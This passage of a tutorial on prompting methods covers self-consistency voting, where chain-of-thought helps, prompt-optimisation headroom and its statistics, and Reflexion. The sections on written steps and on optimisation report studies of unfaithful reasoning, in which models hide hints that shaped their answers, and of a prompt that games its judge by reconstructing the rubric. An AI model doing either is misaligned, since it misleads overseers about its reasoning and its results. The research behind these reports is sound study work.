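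These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes that training may not find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. Two halvings should fit easily into one pass of a network the size of GPT-3, so it probably answered 8 because of what it had learned, not because a transformer can't compute the answer.

### Voting over several attempts

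A slip in any step can spoil the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reduced this risk by running the same prompt $m$ times with random sampling, so that the working varied, and then returning the most common final answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $a_i$ is the answer from attempt $i$. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to its own working, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, so those probabilities were no help in picking out the sound attempts. LaMDA, another Google model, went from 17.1% to 27.7% by voting. Changing the order of the demonstrations 40 times and voting over those answers took it only to 19.2%.

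Voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones give different answers. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote when the errors are spread over many different numbers. But if 45% of the attempts make the same mistake, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an example with a harder version of the juggler problem, in which three quarters of 928 balls are golf balls and seven eighths of the golf balls are blue. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, had to calculate 696 × 7/8 = 609. One of the three outputs shown is correct, but the other two multiply 696 by 0.875 and give 612, so a vote among the three would return 612. Because these three outputs were chosen as examples, they can't show how common such shared errors are.

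Wang and colleagues found that the share of attempts that agree tracked accuracy closely, so a support desk could send a message to a person when the attempts disagree. The method needs short answers that a program can compare, such as a label or a number.

The number of output tokens grows in proportion to $m$. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 attempts, which gave most of the gain. Even that is expensive with models that reason at length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the 670-billion-weight model R1 averaged 17,900 reasoning tokens per question on the hard science test GPQA Diamond. Five attempts would take about 90,000 tokens, or 18 cents per question at an assumed price of $2 per million output tokens. One longer attempt might be a better use of the money, since *Let Me Think!* argues that a long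 chain of thought can match exponentially many short ones.

### Where the gain appears

The early successes were mostly in maths, but people soon began adding "think step by step" to all kinds of prompts. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of an object), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

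They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Individual models gained as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model turned a maths problem into a short Python program, then either answered directly, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Most of the gain came from writing out the calculation rather than from having a plan. The interpreter did better still in most settings. It would also have prevented the mistake of 612 golf balls, because both wrong outputs had set up the right multiplication.

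Sorting support messages mostly takes judgement, so written steps probably won't help much. At the same assumed price of $2 per million output tokens, 100 tokens of steps for each of 100,000 messages would add $20 to the $8 that the short zero-shot prompt costs in input tokens. Written steps are better suited to a rule that involves arithmetic, such as whether a deadline falls within 48 hours of the message, although a few lines of code would be more reliable.

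The measured gain also depends on the wording of the prompt for the direct answer. Kojima and colleagues reported that "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. When they used "The answer is" to ask for the final answer and changed nothing else, accuracy was 54.3% without the steps and 52.3% with them, so the apparent gain of 42 points had come from a badly worded baseline.

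Newer models create the opposite problem, because they often write out their reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured this with two baselines in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

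When asked for an answer, the 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. About two thirds of the long answers on the maths datasets contained reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with a full chain of thought.

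The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it had already given long answers to 79% of the questions, so the instruction could make a difference only on the other 21%. Taking 21% of the 16.0-point gain gives 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. The steps still helped this model, but asking for them added little because it usually wrote them out anyway.

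Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 Wharton School report which found that chain-of-thought prompting most helps models that don't reason unprompted, often older or smaller ones. They object that the models in the report's direct-answer condition were still free to write out their reasoning, which makes the technique look less useful for models that do so. But that is the right baseline for someone deciding whether to add a chain-of-thought instruction to a prompt, since the model will have the same freedom when the prompt is used.

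In the same study, placing five examples with bare answers before GSM8K questions cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points compared with just asking for the answer. Examples without working can therefore stop a model from reasoning when it otherwise would. For tasks with calculations, it is worth including the working in the examples or checking the score without them.

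### What the prompt can still do for a reasoning model

Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to write long working whether or not the prompt asks for it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) catalogues the kinds of sentence they write, including plans for the next calculation and checks like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and don't accept requests with reasoning switched off. Telling these models to think step by step is therefore redundant, and Pushkin and colleagues suspect that imposing a format can interfere with their reasoning.

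The prompt can still influence how long the model reasons. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling models to think hard and giving them a larger budget of reasoning tokens, because this produced more consistent results than letting the model decide how much to reason. The prompt can also supply information the model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as what the support desk means by "urgent" or what format the answer should take.

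More reasoning isn't always better. The same guide cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that tested models on tasks from cognitive psychology. On one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was up to 36.3% less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on questions about what other people know or believe. The reasoning models did better on the ToMBench benchmark but worse in every pairing on another, ToMATO. Where the provider offers a setting for reasoning effort, running the validation set at two or three levels is a better way to choose one than following any general rule.

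### When the written steps hide the cause

Written steps look like an explanation of the answer, and Wei and colleagues suggested using them to find where a model went wrong. They examined 50 wrong answers that LaMDA gave on GSM8K. In 46% of these, the working was right apart from a small slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step, while the rest showed a serious misunderstanding or incoherent reasoning. The distinction is useful because a calculator can fix arithmetic errors, whereas a misunderstanding may call for a clearer instruction. Of 50 correct answers, two had faulty working that happened to end in the right number.

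But the steps can leave out what determined the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers, although their reasoning never mentioned it. Later tests inserted hints into the prompts of reasoning models. In one of these, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

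How often a model acknowledges a hint varies greatly with the hint and the model. In a test by Cornish and Rogers that *Lie to Me* (2026) describes, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rate also depends on whether one reads the reasoning text or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning text but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither, so the final answer omitted the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

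*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. It also argues that searching for the hint's wording is a poor test, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. Its experiments used small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. The argument is somewhat persuasive about what "faithful" should mean, but it doesn't much help someone debugging a prompt, who needs to know about the hint either way.

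Hints are also an artificial case. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests the written steps more directly by inserting errors into them and checking whether the rest of the answer changes. It finds that the steps' influence depends on the difficulty of the task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found problems without any planted hint. With its thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used illogical shortcuts on 13 questions, as human reviewers confirmed, and presented them as ordinary steps. When the researchers showed it these solutions in a separate session, it marked a step in each as clearly illogical.

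The steps are therefore best treated as a source of guesses about the cause, which further runs can test. Suppose the support-desk model labels Alex Turner's message "medium" and its steps cite the trouble with the online portal. One test is to delete the sentence about the portal and run the message again several times. If the label stays "medium", the portal did not determine it, and the cause may lie in the prompt, for example in demonstrations where "medium" is the most common label or comes last. Such an influence is unlikely to appear in the written steps, but changing the demonstrations and running the message again will reveal it.

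## Testing whether a better prompt could help

Suppose the support desk has written its rule for "urgent" into the instruction, added demonstrations and tried two levels of reasoning effort, and the model still mislabels some messages. The next methods cost more, mostly in labelled examples, and they can only pay off if a better prompt exists. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, call the possible gain headroom. It is the best score that any change to the text could reach, minus the current score, while the weights, sampling settings and metric stay the same:

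$$H = \max_p J(p) - J(p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is the prompt in use. Nobody can measure $H$, because that would take a trial of every possible prompt. If someone finds a prompt that is truly 4 points better, $H$ is at least 4 points. If ten attempts bring no improvement, the eleventh still might. A cheap test can at least show whether optimisation is a reasonable bet. It needs a fair baseline, a sound metric, an estimate of the noise and a trial of some varied prompts.

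### How often optimisation helps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested six methods that write candidate prompts and keep those that score well. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, with 20 training questions per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. Of the 72 prompts this produced, 49% scored below a zero-shot prompt. On one task, however, all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt, by up to 6.8 points.

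The 49% of runs that did worse than zero-shot amounts to 35 runs across all four tasks, including the successful one. If all 18 runs on that task improved, 35 of the other 54 (65%) did worse than zero-shot. A loss of a tenth of a point also counts the same as a loss of five. A prompt exactly as good as the baseline will score below it about half the time, so 49% is roughly what one would expect if the optimisers mostly made no difference to performance.

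The results on a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite, fit that reading. Of the 24 combinations of method and task, 14 scored below zero-shot, 3 tied and 7 scored above it. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.1, with an average loss of about a third of a point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the one success to the task rewarding an output format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. Someone who knows about such a format can describe it in the prompt, without an optimiser.

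### A fair baseline and a metric

The baseline should therefore be a prompt that a competent person could write in 15 minutes. It should state the task, the meaning of each label and the form of the answer, and the model should have enough output tokens to finish. A weaker baseline exaggerates the gain from any optimiser, just as the badly worded request for direct answers on StrategyQA exaggerated the gain from step-by-step reasoning.

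Giummarra and colleagues compared a one-line prompt, a hand-written prompt and two optimisers on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition maths problems, the optimiser GEPA raised accuracy over the one-line prompt by 5.6 points on DeepSeek and 7.6 on Qwen. The hand-written prompt achieved a third to a half of that gain, with 2.0 and 4.0 points, although the 2.0 could easily be chance. On HotpotQA, where the model answers questions from several passages, the hand-written prompt did worse than the one-line prompt on both models, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. It is therefore worth testing both a short and a careful prompt and using the better one as the baseline.

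A good baseline prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that optimising the prompts changed the ranking of models considerably. A desk choosing between two models should give each its own reasonable prompt before comparing them.

A faulty metric can also make it look as if there is room for improvement. Giummarra and colleagues checked the 18 maths problems on which GEPA's prompt turned DeepSeek's wrong answers into right ones. In 6 of them, the baseline answer was already correct, but the scoring script rejected its notation, such as 106 instead of 106°. Reading twenty "wrong" answers by hand before optimising would catch many such cases, and fixing the script takes less work than searching for a prompt that gets the model to use the accepted notation.

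### How far the score moves by itself

A score differs from the true average for two reasons. The test contains only some of the possible questions, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_a}{K}\right),$$

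where $V_q$ is the variance in difficulty between questions and $V_a$ is the average variance between answers to one question. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which gives $V_q = 1/12$ and $V_a = 1/6$. Taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it, whereas adding questions shrinks both parts.

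Comparing two prompts question by question removes much of the remaining noise because a hard question is usually hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If only the average scores are compared, the difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two prompts for the same model should agree at least as often as two different models do, so the threshold should fall by a similar amount.

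Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise, unless the model will run at that temperature in use. Always taking the most likely answer turns a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which changes the average score and can make scores vary more between questions.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable scores. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found that the score of an unchanged prompt moved by up to 0.007 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within a day and by 0.028 between days. One prompt fell from about 0.87 to 0.65 on a set of science questions within 48 hours, and the old behaviour later returned. They attribute the drop to a change on the provider's side. They also found a commercial gateway sending calls to a different model during outages. The baseline and the candidates should therefore run on the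 same day, ideally with their calls mixed together, and it helps to log the model name returned with each answer.

### Ten equal prompts and a winner

Zhang and colleagues propose a ten-minute headroom test in which you write 10 to 20 candidate prompts, score them on 20 questions, and run optimisation only if the best one beats zero-shot prompting by more than 2 points. They don't report testing this rule separately, and almost any task would pass it, because one more correct answer out of 20 adds 5 points if each question is marked right or wrong.

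Take ten candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline, with a true accuracy of 70%. On 20 questions each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.102,$$

or about 10 points. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the best candidate will look about 16 points better than it is. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of right answers gives 15.) One question is worth 5 points here, so a candidate passes the 2-point threshold by getting just one more answer right than the baseline. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten does so 86% of the time, although none of them is better.

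Metrics that give partial credit are less noisy, but the rule would still fail with most of them. Suppose the gain over the baseline varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 20 questions then has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the best of ten prompts appears about 5 points better than it is. This overestimate drops below 2 points only if the standard deviation across questions is under 6 points.

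Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. A popular shortcut estimates the largest of $k$ errors as $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ standard errors, which gives 2.15 for ten candidates instead of the correct 1.54. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the shortcut is accurate only for large $k$.

Paired scoring removes part of the error, because only questions on which the candidate and the baseline differ contribute to the measured gain. If they differ on 10% of the questions, in both directions equally often, the standard error of the gain on 20 questions is $\sqrt{0.1/20}$, or 7.1 points. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the baseline's score, which shifts every candidate's gain equally and so doesn't affect which candidate ranks first. In the experiments of Hu and Tang, the part specific to each candidate made up about half of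 the variance. That part has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the best of ten candidates looks about 8 points too good instead of 16.

Scoring the winning prompt and the baseline on a separate test set removes the rest of the bias. Hu and Tang tried this with small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. When they used 16 questions for selection, the final score overstated accuracy on 600 other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias in the reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

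How many fresh questions are enough depends on the size of the gain. Miller gives a formula which, for a paired comparison with one answer per question, becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the per-question difference and $\delta$ is the true gain. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With $v = 0.1$, a 10-point gain takes about 80 questions, a 5-point gain about 310, and a 2-point gain nearly 2,000. Zhang's threshold of 2 points is therefore out of reach for most people who want to test it properly.

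One can also estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce. Giummarra and colleagues took the winner's question-by-question differences from the baseline, subtracted their average so that the true gain was zero, and flipped their signs at random. They did this once for every candidate the optimiser had tried, kept the best average, and repeated the process 20,000 times. They applied this to two optimisers, SkillOpt and GEPA, that had each shown a gain of 6.0 points on maths problems with DeepSeek. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, had tried 20 candidates on 50 problems. Chance gave a median gain of 6.2 points in that setting, and SkillOpt's gain on the held-out problems was 0.4. GEPA had fully scored 3 candidates on 100 problems, where chance gave a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and most of its gain remained on the held-out problems.

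Marchenko and Somov (2026) did a similar calculation in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* for 36 prompts that Gemma 3 12B used to detect toxic comments. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from chance alone. On another task, recognising contradictions between sentences, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from chance, so that gain is hard to dismiss as luck.

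A wide spread of scores across candidate prompts is another sign that a better one could help. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 prompts and collected 128 answers to each question under each prompt. From the variance in the prompts' scores, they subtracted the variance expected from random differences between answers, which left the variance due to real differences between prompts. If the scores of ten prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points and answer noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 3, the real differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 - 9} = 4$ points. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, the real differences were larger than the noise, and optimisation worked. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the noise was larger than the real differences, and optimisation on all 30 problems failed.

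The AIME result still left room for a better prompt. When Gao and colleagues optimised on just the two problems where prompts differed most, they got a prompt that also improved results on other reasoning tests. Different problems had favoured different prompts, so the differences had cancelled out in the average. A headroom test that finds little average difference between prompts is a reason to save money on optimisation, but it doesn't prove that no better prompt exists.

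For the support desk, a sensible test might use ten varied instructions written by a strong model. Scoring them and the baseline once on the 66 validation messages takes 726 calls, which cost a few cents at the prices assumed earlier. If each instruction changes 10% of the urgency labels from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the best of the ten will look about 4 points too good, so the desk then scores the winner and the baseline on the 68 test messages. That many messages gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 11 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point gain, the desk would need to label roughly 240 more messages, which would probably cost far more than the calls.

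### What the model is missing

Even a well-run test doesn't show why answers are wrong, and a prompt can't fix some of the causes. Yang and Li distinguish three kinds of headroom by what keeps the model from scoring higher. The table adds how each kind usually appears in the outputs.

| What is missing | How it usually looks | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or ability | Complete, well-formed answers that are wrong | A stronger model, retrieved documents or fine-tuning |
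| Room to answer | Answers that stop midway or are empty | A higher token limit |
| Correct form | The right content with the wrong label, notation or field | A better prompt |

To test whether a better prompt could make up for missing knowledge, they picked 90 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an academic benchmark on which the model scored about 10%. Six ways of producing a prompt, including GEPA, each got 2 or 3 answers right out of 30. That is too few to tell a useful prompt from a useless one, and a second round with 100 questions found no significant difference either. GEPA had written sensible rules about chemical notation and physics into its prompt, but these didn't help with new questions. On 190 questions from GPQA Diamond, five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, a difference well within noise.

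A prompt can still help in the knowledge category by supplying facts, such as what the support desk means by "urgent". An optimiser can add such a fact only if it can be inferred from the labelled examples.

For the second kind, Yang and Li limited answers to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, and none of the six methods raised it. They conclude that prompts can't make up for too low a limit, which is too strong. In the maths problems that Giummarra and colleagues examined, the other 12 of the 18 improvements came from cases where the baseline had used up its 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the answer, and the model then gave one within the limit. So a prompt can help when the limit is only slightly too low, though raising the limit is simpler to try first.

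Most of the study's optimisation runs used qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, on three business-style tasks: financial analysis, contract extraction and maths. The zero-shot scores were 0.667, 0.977 and 0.844. A hand-written prompt changed them by at most 0.002, and GEPA changed the financial score by 0.0024. Another search started from rules based on a profile of the model's supposed weaknesses, and some of its runs fell to between 0.13 and 0.17. Anyone who deployed that search's output without comparing it with the original prompt could have lost most of the accuracy.

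These results come from very small samples, with 5 examples for development, 8 for validation and 20 held out. Yang and Li treat changes within 0.01 as noise, but they set that margin by scoring the same questions repeatedly, so it doesn't account for which 20 questions they happened to draw. The scores are so close that the model probably gave nearly identical answers under each prompt, but the 20 questions may not have included the kind where the prompt's wording matters.

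On gpt-6, GEPA did find a gain on the financial task. Yang and Li give it as 0.14, but their held-out scores of 0.8914 for the new prompt and 0.7039 for the old one differ by 0.1875. The 0.14 matches a second evaluation of the new prompt, which scored 0.8441. The same prompt therefore scored 0.047 lower in the second evaluation, a drop several times the noise margin. With only 20 questions and one search, the true gain is uncertain.

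Part of the gain came from a section of the prompt where GEPA had reconstructed the scoring rubric from the feedback it received, including the exact template for the summary. When Yang and Li deleted that section, the score fell from 0.8441 to 0.8092. So about 0.035 of the 0.14 gain, a quarter, depended on the rubric, and the remaining 0.105 came from clearer task instructions. They describe the rubric part as gaming the judge, a form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). That is fair if the template matters only for scoring. If users need summaries in that template, the original prompt should have said so, and the 0.035 reflects a fault in the baseline.

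Headroom also depends on the model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma's accuracy on the group where it was initially least accurate, but none of the four gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the headroom test after every model update.

### When a system has several prompts

Many systems split the work between agents, which are model calls with their own prompts. At the support desk, agent A might extract the facts from a message and agent B choose its urgency. If the best prompt for B depends on A's prompt, the two have to be optimised together, and ten candidates for each make 100 combinations. Otherwise they can be optimised separately, in 20 trials.

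Zhang and colleagues tested this by crossing 10 prompts for one agent with 10 for the other and scoring all 100 pairs on 30 questions. Their 18,000 evaluations are enough for six such grids. For each grid they used an analysis of variance, which treats every score as a sum:

$$Y_{ijk} = q_k + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the difficulty of question $k$, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the separate effects of the two prompts, $(ab)_{ij}$ is the extra effect of using them together, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. $F$ is the average variation from the pair effects divided by the average variation from noise, so it should be near 1 if the pair effects are zero. $F$ was below 1 and the p-value was above 0.52 in every test.

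This is decent evidence against large pair effects throughout the grid, but the test could easily miss a single good pair because it spreads the pair effects over $9 \times 9 = 81$ independent comparisons. Suppose one pair among the 100 works 10 points better than its separate effects predict, and the noise has a standard deviation of 30 points per question. The test would then detect the effect less than one time in ten, although a joint optimiser would be looking for such a pair.

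The null result also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the grid. If one prompt made agent A write its facts as a table and only some of B's prompts explained how to read one, the pairing would matter. Ten prompts that all leave A's output format unchanged can't reveal that. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their test at $80, which is reasonable before an expensive joint optimisation. For two agents at a support desk, fixing the format of the messages between them and then improving one prompt at a time is cheaper.

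## Retrying a task with written reflections: Reflexion

Reflexion retries a single task, each time adding the model's notes on its earlier failures to the prompt. This requires a signal that an attempt has failed, and it gives the model extra attempts. Either of these can raise the success rate without the notes, so it is hard to work out how much the notes add.

### The loop

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. The actor is a language model that attempts the task, producing text or actions. The evaluator scores the resulting trajectory. Depending on the task, it may be a set of program tests, a hand-written rule, a comparison with the known answer or another call to a language model. The self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier notes, and writes a new note. For attempt $t$,

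$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad s_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, m),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory, $r_t$ the score, $m$ the store of earlier reflections and $s_t$ the new one. The new reflection joins $m$, and the actor starts again with $m$ in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out.

The actor's input also includes everything it has done so far in the current attempt. Shinn and colleagues call this its short-term memory and the reflections its long-term memory. The long-term memory holds the last three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming.

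One published Reflexion trace comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household simulations, where the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent found both objects on desk 1, took the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The reflection's diagnosis was wrong, but it still helped because it recorded where the lamp was.

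### A coding task with a failed test

For programming, the model first writes its own tests from the task description. The system discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six. The following run is invented but uses the same set-up. The support desk wants a function that returns True if a deadline falls within the 48 hours after a message arrives. The first attempt is:

```python
def due_soon(received, deadline):
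    return (deadline - received).days <= 2
```

In one of the tests, the message arrives on Monday at 09:00 and the deadline is Wednesday at 14:00, which is 53 hours later. The test expects False, but the function returns True because `.days` counts only whole days. The self-reflection model reads the code and the failed test and writes:

> `.days` drops the leftover hours, so 53 hours counted as 2 days. I should compare the full interval with 48 hours.

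The actor then receives its first function, the test results and this note, and writes:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def due_soon(received, deadline):
    return deadline - received <= timedelta(hours=48)
```

All six tests pass, so the loop stops and submits the function. But the function wrongly returns True for a deadline that passed last week. If none of the six tests includes a past deadline, reflection won't find the mistake, because the evaluator has already accepted the code.

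### In what sense this is reinforcement learning

Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning. An attempt corresponds to an episode and the evaluator's score to the reward. They treat the policy as the model's weights together with the contents of its memory, so each new note changes the policy. The note acts like a gradient because it indicates how the policy should change. Writing it also involves credit assignment, which means deciding which of many actions caused a bad outcome. A conventional algorithm needs scores from many episodes to do this, whereas the self-reflection model makes a guess from one trajectory.

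The analogy is limited because nothing in the procedure ensures that the next policy has a higher expected score. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee of success. Unlike a weight update, these notes also don't carry over to other tasks.

### Results in 2023

The table gives the main results as percentages. The ALFWorld results are for GPT-3, and the rest are for GPT-4. MBPP is a set of basic programming problems, and Leetcode Hard is a set of 40 difficult ones.

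| Task | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion | Source of the failure signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | about 75 | 97 | Hand-written rule |
| HotpotQA, passages in the prompt, 100 questions | 68 | 80 | Correct answer |
| HotpotQA, searching Wikipedia, 100 questions | 39 | 51 | Correct answer |
| HumanEval, Python | 80 | 91 | Tests written by the model |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60 | 68 | Tests written by the model |
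| Leetcode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15 | Tests written by the model |
| MBPP, Rust | 71 | 75 | Tests written by the model |
| MBPP, Python | 80 | 77 | Tests written by the model |

On ALFWorld, the agent had 12 attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved once any attempt succeeded. A rule made the agent write a reflection and start again when it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The baseline agent used ReAct, a prompt format in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions. It started again under the same rule but without writing a reflection, and it stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt. This is good evidence that the reflections helped, because both agents could retry.

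On HotpotQA, the system kept trying a question until it had failed three times in a row. Without reflections, the model never solved a question on a retry after first getting it wrong, even when sampling at temperature 0.7.

Reflexion did not help on WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online shop for products that match customers' requests. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They explain that an agent in WebShop has to come up with quite different search queries, whereas ALFWorld lists the places an agent can go. A weak model may not benefit either. StarChat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion.

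The Reflexion paper attributes the method's drop in accuracy on MBPP in Python to faulty tests. Programs that passed the model's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But the rate was also 16% on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion gained about 4 points, so false passes can't be the whole explanation. In the same analysis, 59% of the Python programs on MBPP that failed the tests were in fact correct, which looks equally important. Most repairs therefore started from correct code and could break it.

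### Signal, extra attempts and reflection

A loop like this can improve on a single attempt for three reasons: it learns which attempts failed, it gets more attempts, and it writes reflections. The first two are enough for a large gain. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of solving a task on each try, the tries are independent, and a reliable check picks out a success. Three tries then succeed with probability

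$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 0.784.$$

If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a $1 - 0.6^3 = 78.4\%$ chance of solving it within three, and reflection has to beat that figure. If the notes raise the chance to 50% on the second and third tries, the total is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.5^2 = 85\%$. If the model instead repeats its first faulty approach and the chance falls to 30%, the total is 70.6%, which is worse than retrying without notes.

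A retry with reflection also takes more compute, because the model writes the note and rereads its earlier work. If it takes twice as much as a plain try, then one plain try and two reflective retries use as much compute as five plain tries, which have a 92.2% chance of at least one success. To match that, the notes would have to raise the chance of success on each retry from 40% to 64%.

The calculation can also overestimate how well plain retries work, since 40% is usually an average over tasks. If the model has an 80% chance of solving half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest, the average is still 40%, but three tries solve only 49.6% of the tasks. The remaining failures need something new in the prompt. ALFWorld and HotpotQA seem to have been like this, as plain retries soon stopped helping. The only safe way to find the baseline is to run the plain retries.

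Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On the 50 hardest Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try. With reflections but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when the code was correct and went on editing it. With tests but no reflections it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. This suggests that tests and reflections are useful only together, but each 8-point difference is just four problems. On 100 HotpotQA questions, adding a reflection to a prompt that already contained the record of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 points. The differences on both benchmarks are small enough to be partly chance.

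On HotpotQA, too, a failure signal can reveal the answer. One question was which of two musicians, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, had belonged to more bands. The model chose Doherty and learned that this was wrong. On its second attempt it counted seven bands for each man but answered Craig, which was the expected answer. As with the support desk's urgency labels, the model could get the answer by elimination, whatever its reflection contained.

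### Code repair on an equal budget

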